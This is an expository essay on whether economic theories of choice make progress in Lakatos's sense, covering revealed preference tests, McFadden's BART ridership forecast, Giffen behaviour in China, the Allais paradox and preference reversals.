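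Hands looked for such predictions in the case histories. Among those that used Lakatos's terms consistently, he found that few reported a novel fact. He named three apparent exceptions: Weintraub's 1988 chapter, a paper by Blaug on Keynes, and Rodney Maddock's study of rational expectations, the theory that people forecast as well as their information allows. Whether even these count depends on the definition of novelty, and they cover only a small part of what economists regard as their major theoretical advances.

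Unlike Weintraub, Blaug saw no meaningful empirical progress in general equilibrium theory. Salanti (2012), in *Two short essays on Mark Blaug’s last intellectual battles*, points out that this makes it puzzling that most economists held the theory in high esteem for decades. Blaug and Weintraub disagreed partly because Blaug judged the theory by itself, whereas Weintraub credited it with the applied research it was supposed to guide.

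Many of the predictions economists do make are also vague. Rosenberg (1989), in *Are generic predictions enough?*, argued that economics had so far been limited to generic predictions, which give the kind of change to expect but not the amount. Hands makes a similar point about comparative statics, which can often show only whether a quantity will rise, fall or stay the same. Predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting both its direction and its size, so a successful prediction of this sort is only weak evidence for the theory.

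### New derivations of old facts

Mäki agrees that a new economic model seldom predicts a previously unknown fact. He adds that economists instead value skilful new ways of deriving familiar facts from standard theory. He counts this as progress of some sort but is unsure how much weight to give it.

Akerlof's model of the used-car market, for example, explains the well-known fact that a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will offer about $7,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then realize that only bad cars are for sale and offer $4,000. The low price of used cars is not use-novel, because Akerlof set out to explain it. He also applied the same mechanism to the difficulty older people have in buying health insurance. That difficulty was already known too,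 but it follows from the mechanism without new assumptions, so it supports the model better than the low price does.

Deriving a known fact is less impressive when it is easy to do. Salanti discusses models of why manufacturers sell through independent retailers. In 1988 Giacomo Bonanno and John Vickers showed that two competing manufacturers can both gain from doing so. Each charges its retailer a high wholesale price, which keeps shop prices up, and recovers the retailer's profit through a franchise fee. Their result requires each retailer to know its rival's contract. In 2012 Marco Pagnozzi and Salvatore Piccolo considered secret contracts. The manufacturers then gain if a retailer that gets an unexpected offer assumes its rival got a similar one, but not if it draws no conclusion about the rival's contract. Every firm maximizes profit in all of these models. The existence of franchises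 is therefore poor evidence that firms maximize profit, because an economist who already knows that franchises exist can choose retailer beliefs that make them profitable.

### What utility maximization rules out

Purchase records allow a more direct test. Suppose a shopper who always prefers more food to less spends $10 a week on bread and cheese.

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | What she buys for $10 | Cost of the other week's basket |
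|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | $8 |

In week 1 a shopper buys the cheese-heavy basket even though the bread-heavy one is $2 cheaper, so she must prefer the cheese-heavy basket. In week 2 she buys the bread-heavy basket even though the cheese-heavy one is now $2 cheaper, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

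The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, define it as follows. Let pᵗ be the prices at time t and qᵗ the basket bought. The basket qᵗ is revealed preferred to qᵛ if the shopper could have afforded qᵛ at the time,

pᵗ · qᵗ ≥ pᵗ · qᵛ,

and strictly revealed preferred if she would have had money left over. GARP holds if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the last basket in the chain is not strictly revealed preferred to the first.

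Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximizing some continuous, increasing and quasi-concave utility function. Quasi-concave means, roughly, that the function never assigns a mixture of two baskets lower utility than both of them. Because the theorem covers every function of this kind, an economist who finds a violation can't blame it on choosing the wrong formula for utility.

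The shopper may also have had guests in week 2, or bread left over from week 1. Cherchye and colleagues also describe a household in which chance decides whether Ann or Bob does the shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob buys two of milk for each of cereal. Each could be maximizing a utility function, but their combined purchases fit the definition of a random consumer.

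A violation of GARP is also an opportunity for a money pump. A trader able to store food could buy each of our shopper's baskets in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to her in the week when she pays $10 for it, making $4 in total. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum used the size of such profits to measure how badly households violate the axiom. They found many violations in a panel of food purchases, but most were mild.

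The most popular measure of severity is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It equals 1 for a shopper who satisfies GARP, and the shortfall from 1 is the share of her budget that we must let her waste on each purchase to call her an approximate maximizer. Our shopper scores 0.8. There is no agreed cut-off. Hal Varian suggested 0.95, though he admitted that his reasons were mostly sentimental, and researchers have also used 0.90 and 0.99.

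### Shoppers who choose at random

Passing the test may mean very little. Suppose our shopper picks a point at random on each week's budget line, the set of baskets that cost exactly $10. She violates GARP only if her week 1 basket was affordable in week 2 and her week 2 basket was affordable in week 1. Each of these has a one-in-three chance, so she would violate GARP one time in nine and pass the other eight times without having any preferences.

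If she has $30 to spend in week 2 instead, every basket on her new budget line would have been too expensive in week 1, so she cannot fail the test whatever she buys. National statistics often have the same problem because total spending rises in most years. Varian's 1982 finding that postwar American consumption satisfied GARP was therefore weak support for the theory.

In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out that a high pass rate may mean that the theory succeeds or that almost any behavior would pass. To distinguish the two, they subtract the pass rate of random choices from that of real ones, a measure based on Reinhard Selten's work. If 95% of households pass and 90% of random shoppers would too, the theory scores only 0.05. They applied the measure to a panel of households and found that it can radically change one's view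 of how well the theory performs.

Cherchye and colleagues assume that a consumer chooses at random until her purchases show otherwise. For each purchase they record the proportions in which she bought the goods, shuffle these proportions among her budgets, and recalculate the efficiency index for every shuffle. In an invented example with nine purchases, the consumer scores 0.984, which most researchers would accept as nearly rational. About 2.5% of the 362,880 possible shuffles score at least as well. This is fairly good evidence against random choice, but the same score would be weak evidence if a consumer's budgets let nearly every shuffle score as well. Researchers who now give GARP tests to AI models face the same difficulty in interpreting a high score.

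### Rejections of homogeneity

Many earlier studies tested the theory by fitting demand equations to spending on food, clothing and other broad groups of goods. One restriction they checked was homogeneity. If x(p, m) is what a consumer buys at prices p with income m, then for any positive number λ

x(λp, λm) = x(p, m).

If all prices and a consumer's income double, she can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, so she should buy the same things. Anton Barten tested this prediction on Dutch data in 1969 and rejected it. Others rejected it for other countries, and when Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer rejected it for Britain in 1980, they could describe the result as standard.

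Homogeneity requires much less than coherent preferences. Becker's random shoppers satisfy it too, because their purchases depend only on what they can afford. Passing the tests would therefore not have shown that anyone maximizes utility. The failures were more troubling, because they cast doubt on a property that even a theory of random shopping implies.

Economists kept the theory and revised the equations. Deaton and Muellbauer noticed that when they imposed homogeneity, the errors for neighbouring years tended to have the same sign. They suspected the equations left out the time people take to adjust to new prices. Kenneth Laitinen had argued in 1978 that the usual statistical test rejects homogeneity far too often when there are many goods and few years of data.

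Keuzenkamp and Barten (1995), in *Rejection without falsification*, conclude that the researchers were never really trying to refute the theory of the consumer. They interpret the episode as a series of sophisticated specification searches, in which economists looked for better equations. *Demand Systems* (1989) complains more bluntly that economists who assume the theory always holds should impose its restrictions from the start and stop testing them.

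By Lakatos's standards, economists were entitled to protect the theory, but their revisions should have led to something new. Laitinen's revision did, because anyone can generate artificial data that satisfy homogeneity and count how often the test wrongly rejects it. Slow adjustment is also a reasonable idea, and an economist could test it by forecasting spending in later years. But if she only adds past prices to the equation until it passes the homogeneity test, her revision is ad hoc₁, and the better fit is no evidence for the theory because she searched for it.

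### Ridership on the BART railway

One of the best candidates for a successful novel prediction comes from transport. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters around San Francisco before a new railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), was available to them. They used the answers to forecast that 6.3% of commuters would travel by BART. The official forecast was 15%. When the team surveyed commuters again in 1975, the share was 6.2%.

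McFadden assumed that each traveller chooses the option with the highest utility. Part of the utility, V, depends on features that researchers can measure, such as time and cost. The rest varies from person to person in ways they cannot observe. If this unobserved part follows a particular bell-like distribution, independently for each option, the share of travellers who choose option i is

exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

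Suppose a survey shows that each minute of travel lowers V by 0.04 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. Driving takes 40 minutes and costs $2, and the bus takes 60 minutes and costs 40 cents. Both have V = −2.6, so each attracts half of the commuters. A planned train will take 50 minutes and cost $2.60, which gives V = −3.3. The formula predicts that about 20% of commuters will take the train once it opens.

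The BART forecast was use-novel, because the team estimated the model's parameters from trips made without the railway. It also predicted an amount, which makes it more impressive than Rosenberg's generic predictions. But its accuracy was partly luck, as McFadden acknowledged. The standard error was about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 4% or 9% would have been unsurprising. The model was less accurate on other details. It predicted that about 56% would drive alone, when about 60% did, and it greatly overestimated how many BART passengers would walk to the station.

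The utility assumption contributed the idea that a new means of transport is a bundle of familiar features, which people weigh as they did before. Without some such assumption, a survey of drivers and bus passengers could not have produced a forecast for a railway. The weights had to be estimated, and almost any positive weights would have been compatible with the theory. The official forecast came from a model of total traffic between districts, so McFadden's team had better data as well as a different theory. Measuring how much the theory helped would require giving the same survey to a forecaster who did not assume maximization.

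The formula does not require maximization. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had derived it in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This assumption can fail badly. If half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus, the formula implies that a third will use each. Surely most drivers would keep driving. McFadden knew of the problem, and later models allow some options to be closer substitutes than others. These models change the distribution of the unobserved part of utility but still assume maximization.

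### Giffen behaviour in China

Economists call it Giffen behaviour when a poor family buys more bread because the price has risen. Alfred Marshall attributed the example to Robert Giffen in 1895, but for more than a century nobody produced convincing evidence of a real case.

In 2008, Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller reported evidence of Giffen behavior, in which people consume less of a good when its price falls. From a sample of about 1,300 poor urban households in two Chinese provinces, they gave randomly chosen households vouchers that made their staple food cheaper for five months. In Hunan, where the staple was rice, households with vouchers ate less rice, and more again when the vouchers ended. The evidence was weaker for wheat in Gansu.

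Jensen and Miller had reasoned that Giffen behaviour should depend on how poor a household is. Suppose a family needs ten portions of food a day, prefers meat to rice and has $12. Rice costs $1 a portion and meat $2, so the family buys eight portions of rice and two of meat. If rice falls to 75 cents, the family can afford 3.6 portions of meat and needs only 6.4 of rice. A family with just $7 cannot buy ten portions at either price, so it spends everything on rice and buys 9.3 portions instead of seven when the price falls. Giffen behaviour should therefore appear among the poor but not among the very poorest, and the Hunan results broadly followed this pattern.

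The table applies the four senses of novelty to both cases.

| Case | Temporal: unknown when the theory appeared | Zahar: not part of the problem the theory was built to solve | Worrall: not used to build the theory | Musgrave: no rival explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART ridership | Yes | No, since McFadden's team built the model to forecast it | Yes | Doubtful, since Luce's assumption leads to the same formula |
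| Giffen behaviour | Partly, since Marshall had described it without good evidence | No, since the subsistence account was meant to explain it | Yes, for the experimental results | Doubtful, since a simple shopping rule leads to the same purchases |

Zahar's definition of a novel fact works poorly here because it would disqualify any deliberate forecast, even if nobody could have known the outcome. Worrall's definition is more useful, and both cases meet it.

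The Giffen result is also better evidence about how people choose than an ordinary fall in demand. Becker's random shoppers would not have produced it, because on average they buy less of anything that becomes more expensive. But utility maximization did not predict the result either, since the Slutsky equation allows demand to rise or fall when a price rises. If the Hunan households had eaten more rice when it was cheap, no economist would have given up the theory. Jensen and Miller got their prediction by assuming that poor people want enough to eat first and better food second. The random assignment of vouchers then let them attribute the change in diet to the price. A family that simply followed the rule "fill ten bowls, with as much meat as we can afford" would have bought the same food.

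## Laboratory violations of expected utility and how economists responded

An economist who finds a violation in household data can always suspect that something unrecorded happened, such as guests visiting in the second week. An experimenter can rule out many of these excuses, because she sets the options, tells her subjects the exact probabilities and can pay them according to their choices. Experimental evidence against expected utility theory has accumulated since the 1950s. Economists' response to it is a good test of whether they would protect their hard core against any evidence.

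### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that is now standard. In a modern version, an urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white balls and 10 blue ones. The player picks an option, draws a ball and receives the prize that option assigns to the ball's colour.

| | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
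| Option B | nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
| Option C | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Option D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Someone who prefers A to B must have

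u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

This is the opposite of what her first choice implied, whatever utilities we assign. In the table, A and B pay the same if the ball is white, and so do C and D. Without the white column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The independence axiom requires the player to ignore that column, but people who choose A and D do not. Economists call this the common consequence effect.

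Allais meant the example as an attack on the normative theory, since he thought the choices were perfectly reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed his own axioms for expected utility, at first made the same choices. He then set the options out in a table much like this one, decided that he had been wrong to prefer D, and reversed his preference. Economists did not mainly treat the choices as evidence about how people behave until the late 1970s. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) cites a well-known experiment from that time, in which 82% of respondents took the safe option in the first choice and 83% took the riskier one in the second.

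### Rates and stakes

Later experiments have found very different rates of the Allais paradox. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the finding is fragile. The examples below come from their data. John Conlisk tested American students in 1989, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared the Dutch public with Dutch students in 2012, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues published their experiments in 2016.

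| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, hypothetical | $8.8 million | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, hypothetical, draw described in steps | $8.8 million | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, public, hypothetical | $5.7 million | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, public, hypothetical | $28 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
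| Huck and Müller, public, real money | $28 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students, real money | $28 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real money | $23 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

High stakes make the Allais pattern more common. Because nobody can afford to run the experiment with real millions, it is hard to separate the effect of the prizes' size from the effect of their being imaginary. Huck and Müller also tested small prizes, and their Dutch respondents violated expected utility about as often with an imaginary $28 as with a real $28, so the size of the prizes made the difference in that study.

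The good results for small prizes are weaker evidence for expected utility than they look. With $28 as the top prize and about $5.60 in the middle, a player who takes B instead of A accepts a 1% risk of losing $5.60 for a 10% chance of $22 more. Most people would probably take that gamble, and they would take D for the same reason. Almost any theory of choice allows this pair of choices, so passing the test shows little, much as a shopper's satisfying GARP shows little when her budgets make a violation impossible. People who tossed a coin for each choice would pass half the time, about as often as Conlisk's students did with millions at stake. However, coin-tossing cannot explain why 44% of those students chose A and D while only 7% chose B and C.

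The last row of the table is the most surprising. In Allais's version, option B moves 11 points of probability from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. Baillon and colleagues moved 20 points to the top prize and 25 to nothing, so the second choice was between a 45% chance of about $9 and a 20% chance of $23. Most subjects gambled in the first choice (B) and played safe in the second (C). Choosing B and C violates the independence axiom just as choosing A and D does. Experimenters can therefore make the paradox vanish or reverse, but this does not support expected utility theory.

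In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues reanalysed the 81 experiments and found the same split. In the experiments that used Allais's probabilities, subjects who chose A and D outnumbered those who chose B and C by 17 percentage points. In the rest, subjects who chose B and C were ahead by 3 points. More than 40% of the experiments had used Allais's probabilities, so much of the evidence came from the case he had chosen.

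### Mistakes or preferences

Allais's second example, the common ratio effect, led to a dispute about whether such choices reflect preferences. Most people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000. If we divide both chances by four, many of them prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory, because dividing both chances by four does the same to both expected utilities and leaves their order unchanged.

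But it also shrinks the gap between them. Consider a woman who maximizes expected utility, mildly prefers the sure $3,000 and sometimes chooses the wrong option. Mistakes are more likely when the gap is small. If she takes the sure sum 88% of the time, a standard model of random error implies that she will take the 25% chance of $3,000 only 62% of the time. In a group of people exactly like her, 33% would make the pair of choices that violates the theory in the usual direction and only 7% would make the opposite pair. An experimenter would see a clear common ratio effect even though everyone in the group has coherent preferences.

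To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 participants to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can also mislead, and propose a stricter test of choices. Error can shrink the woman's majority for the $3,000 option but can't turn it into a minority, so they count an effect only if the majority switches sides. On this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. The test can fail for groups, since a majority can also switch if most members mildly prefer the safe option and a large minority strongly prefers the gamble.

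The best evidence comes from repeated choices by the same person. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues' *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* reports an experiment in which 115 students in Zurich made each choice 11 times and were timed. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the experimenters could often establish what a student preferred from choice frequencies and response times, without assuming any particular kind of error. Across three common ratio problems, between 52% and 65% of students whose preferences they could establish preferred the riskier option when both chances were low, but only 9% to 14% preferred it when the alternative was certain. Two of the three common consequence problems showed a weaker effect. Error does not account for these results, though it may well account for some of the older ones.

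### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered a different kind of violation. In 1968 they had noticed that people who choose between bets pay most attention to the chances of winning, whereas people who put a price on a bet pay most attention to how much they could win. As Hausman (1992), in *On dogmatism in economics*, recounts, this observation led them to the experiments they published in 1971. They made up pairs of bets like this one, each worth about $3.85 on average:

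- **The P bet:** 35 chances in 36 of winning $4; otherwise the player loses $1.
- **The $ bet:** 11 chances in 36 of winning $16; otherwise the player loses $1.50.

Subjects chose between the two bets and, at another point in the session, priced each one. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many to choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. In *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) reports how often this happened as a share of all choices.

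| Experiment | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

Suppose a subject asks $5 for the $ bet and $3 for the P bet. If she values each bet at the price she asks, the $ bet is as good to her as $5, $5 is better than $3, and $3 is as good as the P bet. By transitivity she should choose the $ bet, but she chooses the P bet.

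For the experiments with real bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic needed a procedure that gave subjects a reason to name honest prices. They used one that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised in 1964. The subject states the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer; otherwise she keeps the bet and plays it. Someone who values a bet at $3 gains nothing by asking for $5, because she would miss a $4 offer she would have liked to accept.

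Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the risk, but not far enough. The P bet needs only a small adjustment, so this distorts its price little, but it leads people to overprice the $ bet. The same explanation implies that the opposite reversal should be rare, and it was. In Lakatos's terms, reversals were an anomaly for the economists and a confirmed novel prediction for the psychologists, who had built their hypothesis on other data. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers who staked their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

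Economists published no response until 1979, when David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that unpaid subjects had not thought hard about their answers, and that subjects who played many real bets had become bolder as their winnings grew. They therefore paid one group a flat $7 and let the other play for real money. To keep winnings from building up, only one decision, drawn at random at the end, counted. Choices of a P bet conflicted with the subject's own prices 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the real-money group.

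A third suspicion was that people habitually overstate their selling price, as they would in a market. When Grether and Plott asked instead for the exact sum people considered as good as the bet, the rate of reversals hardly changed. They concluded that reversals were real and inconsistent with preference theory as economists usually stated it.

Sceptical economists tried again in two studies in 1982. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel multiplied the prizes by 100 in play money, which they later exchanged for shares of 2,000 real Swiss francs. The reversal rate was 45%, compared with 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's study. Robert Reilly put the subjects' starting money on their desks to make losses feel real, and told some of them the average payoff of each bet. He also found fewer reversals, but they were still common.

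### From explaining away to asking why

These early attempts to explain the reversals away all changed the protective belt. Their proponents still assumed that people have settled preferences, but suspected that subjects didn't care about the outcome, misunderstood the procedure or answered dishonestly. These suspicions were acceptable by Lakatos's standards, since each implied that reversals would largely disappear under some condition that an experimenter could arrange. But most of the reversals remained when experimenters arranged those conditions, which makes the revisions ad hoc₂.

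In the second half of the 1980s, some economists tried to explain preference reversals without giving up transitivity. Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out that the selling procedure is itself a gamble. Someone who asks $5 for a bet gets cash if the random offer is above $5 and keeps the bet if it is below, and her best asking price is sure to equal the bet's worth to her only if she obeys the independence axiom. People who violate that axiom might therefore produce reversals even though their preferences are transitive. Allais had already given economists reason to doubt independence, so accepting this explanation meant giving up little that they did not already have reason to question.

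Whether that changed the protective belt or the core depends on the programme. Independence belongs to the core of expected utility theory, but Weintraub's core for the neoclassical programme requires only that agents have preferences and optimize, so an economist could drop independence and remain within the neoclassical programme. Other economists argued that experienced traders in markets would not show preference reversals, hoping to confine them to the laboratory.

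The appeal to independence could also be tested. In 1989 James Cox and Seth Epstein had subjects price two bets, play the one they had priced higher and sell the other for a fixed fee. This procedure removed the random offers, but subjects still reversed their preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used another procedure that did not rely on independence. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive preferences and most of the rest to subjects overpricing the $ bet.

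Accepting that result meant changing the core. Braga calls the assumption at stake procedure invariance, meaning that a person's preferences do not depend on how someone asks about them. He treats it as part of the definition of a theory of rational choice. An economist who gives it up must specify which question elicits the preferences he attributes to an agent. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had proposed keeping procedure invariance and giving up transitivity, which changes a different part of the core.

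More recent work has examined when and why reversals occur. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, gave subjects cash and asked what chance of winning a stated prize they would need to swap it. When subjects answered with a probability instead of a price, they reversed less often, and a model of random choice could explain the reversals that remained. These results do not show that subjects had stable preferences, because Collins and James also estimated each subject's attitude to risk under each procedure and found no correlation between the estimates. A person who seemed cautious under one procedure could easily seem bold under another. Subjects who made more errors within a procedure also sometimes showed fewer reversals across procedures, so a low reversal rate shows that two sets of answers match but not that the answers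 are sensible.

### Dogmatism and the weak link

Blaug and other followers of Popper see dogmatism in the way economists handle unwelcome evidence. They trace it to a method John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, in which economists take their basic laws as established, deduce what should happen and attribute any failed prediction to a disturbing cause. Under this method, no result can count against the laws. Much in the history of preference reversals supports the charge. Economists ignored the finding for eight years, and the first to take it up, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit it. They confirmed it, but still advised their colleagues to keep preference theory because no available alternative covered as wide a range of behaviour.

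Hausman agrees that Mill's rule is dogmatic but denies that economists follow it. He thinks they rely on what he calls the weak-link principle, that when several premises together lead to a false conclusion, we should blame the most doubtful one. With market data, the most doubtful premises are nearly always the auxiliary assumptions.

A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let L be a basic law, such as transitivity, and let A be the claim that all the auxiliary assumptions are true. Suppose that L and A are independent, that together they imply a prediction, and that a failed prediction tells us only that they are not both true. Then the probability of the law after the failure is

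P(L | not both) = P(L) × [1 − P(A)] / [1 − P(L) × P(A)].

Suppose an economist who is 90% sure of the law tests it on market data. The test also requires assumptions about tastes, incomes, expectations and much else, and she thinks there is only a 30% chance that all of them are true. If the prediction fails, her confidence in the law should fall to 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.73, or about 86%, and her confidence that all the assumptions are true should fall to about 4%. She is right to blame the assumptions, so a critic who sees her keep the law after the failure cannot tell whether she is being dogmatic.

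Now suppose she tests the same law in a careful experiment, where she is 95% sure of the auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, her confidence in the law should fall to 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.145, or about 31%. She can no longer reasonably blame the auxiliary assumptions, as she could with market data. On this view, Grether and Plott proceeded well whatever their motives, because each alternative explanation they ruled out strengthened the auxiliary assumptions and left the theory more exposed to refutation.

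The calculation also shows that the weak-link principle has a limit, which favours Blaug. If market predictions keep failing, each time with a new, independent set of auxiliary assumptions, every failure multiplies the odds on the law by 0.7. After ten failures, the economist's confidence should fall to about 20%. Blaming the auxiliary assumptions for a long run of failures is reasonable only if the same faulty assumption lies behind many of them, or if successful predictions have made up for them. Someone who blames the auxiliary assumptions every time without counting the failures is behaving as Blaug says.

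Hausman chose preference reversals as an illustration and says that one case proves nothing. He returns to it in *Casting off Dogmatism* (2023), where he stresses how much economists' attitudes now differ from their first reactions. He attributes the dogmatism that remained to their vision of economics as a separate science, in which a few causes account for everything important and psychology has little to add. This fits the episode better than Blaug's explanation does. Once economists ran the experiments, they accepted results they had hoped not to find. The long delay came earlier, when they assumed that work in psychology journals did not concern them.

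### Anomalies without a replacement

Grether and Plott's advice to keep preference theory for lack of an alternative is also close to what Lakatos taught. Hausman, who partly follows Lakatos here, holds that an anomaly calls for a fundamental change only when there is a theory that accommodates it and can still do what the old theory does. Until then, economists may treat the Allais choices as an exception and ignore them for most purposes. This view fits the dates well, since economists tolerated Allais's example for a quarter of a century and its standing changed when rivals such as prospect theory appeared around 1980. Hausman's own example of a rival is the philosopher Isaac Levi's proposal to drop completeness.

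How demanding this condition is depends on what counts as the old theory's work. Hausman includes its mathematical convenience and its use in advising people as well as describing them. A theory of how people actually choose, including their mistakes, can't easily match it as a source of advice, even if it predicts better. Under this condition, expected utility theory's normative appeal can therefore protect it from evidence against its descriptive claims, although Hausman allows that a large enough advantage in prediction would outweigh this.

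The rival theories have also had trouble with prediction. McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 study also included an experiment with 2,102 participants, covering many combinations of probabilities that earlier researchers had left out. Over much of this range, participants showed a modest common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a preference for mixtures. One such mixture gives a 90% chance of a sure $27 and a 10% chance of playing for $35. Participants tended to value it above both the $27 and the plain bet on $35, whereas for an expected-utility maximizer its value must lie between the two. None of the leading alternative theories, as economists usually specify them, predicts these three patterns together.

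Atanasov (2013), in *Toward Global Neoclassical Economics*, concludes from a similar pattern of failures that expected utility theory is "relatively" degenerating in Lakatos's sense. Theorists responded to the anomalies by weakening the axioms, especially independence, but the later weakened versions also failed to describe how people choose. Following the philosopher Philippe Mongin, he contrasts this with physics, where Einstein's theory yields Newton's results as a special case.

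Several of the generalized theories replace each probability p with a weight w(p), and setting w(p) = p gives exactly expected utility. But they have no rule for when people will weigh probabilities this way, comparable to the physicist's rule that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough at low speeds. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* fills part of this gap by proving that if someone's choices satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the axioms, some expected-utility function comes close to representing them. Experimenters still have to find out for whom, and for which gambles, the relaxed axioms hold.

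Atanasov's verdict is also too quick, because he does not examine what the individual theories predict. Weakening an axiom to fit a known anomaly is ad hoc₁ only if the new theory predicts nothing further. He instead criticizes neoclassical economics for failing to predict the global financial crisis, a failure that has little to do with the independence axiom.

He reports an opposing view from the decision theorist Robert Nau, who compares the newer theories to wings added to an old building whose foundations are intact. Nau's evidence includes a 1989 conference in Santa Cruz that the psychologist Ward Edwards organized, with leading researchers from every camp. Edwards asked them whether maximizing expected utility is the right rule for deciding under uncertainty, and whether the evidence had shown that people do not follow it. By his account, everyone answered yes to both.

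## Whether incentives, experience and exploitation make people coherent

Many defenders of expected utility theory accept that people violate it in the laboratory but doubt that these violations matter elsewhere. They argue that incoherent choices cost money, so people with enough at stake and enough practice will stop making them. Similarly, proponents of coherence-based AI theory expect training to remove incoherent behavior because it is wasteful.

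Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, sets out the economists' argument that a consumer whose preferences break the standard rules is open to a money pump. Some conclude that the losses will bankrupt her, so people like her won't play an important part in the economy. Others observe that such ruinous trading is uncommon and infer that the preferences behind it must be uncommon too.

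The argument requires that somebody can exploit the consumer, and that she then either notices the loss and works out what caused it, or loses so much that she leaves the market. If she does neither, she may go on losing for years.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

In 1996 Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals in 1979, gave this defence its best-known form, the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that each person has coherent preferences, but that biases can influence her choices when a task is unfamiliar. He held that with enough incentives and experience, her considered choices reflect her stable preferences. Psychologists would then only have to explain the deviations.

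Daniel Kahneman objected that this was like taking accurate eyesight for granted and studying only optical illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. He thought coherent choices need a psychological explanation as much as incoherent ones do. Sugden points out that Kahneman had been less sceptical in 1979, when he and Amos Tversky wrote, without offering evidence, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them.

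In Lakatos's terms, Plott's hypothesis belongs to the protective belt, and it adds testable content because it implies that anomalies will shrink with practice. Its weakness is that it doesn't define "sufficient" experience. A defender who responds to every persistent anomaly by asking for more experience, without saying how much, has made an ad hoc₁ revision.

### Running money pumps on people

The most direct test is to exploit people and see whether they change. The subject described earlier chose the P bet (a likely small prize) over the $ bet (an unlikely large one), but priced the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. An experimenter who holds her to these answers can sell her the $ bet for $5, let her swap it for the P bet she prefers, and buy the P bet back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and with no bet.

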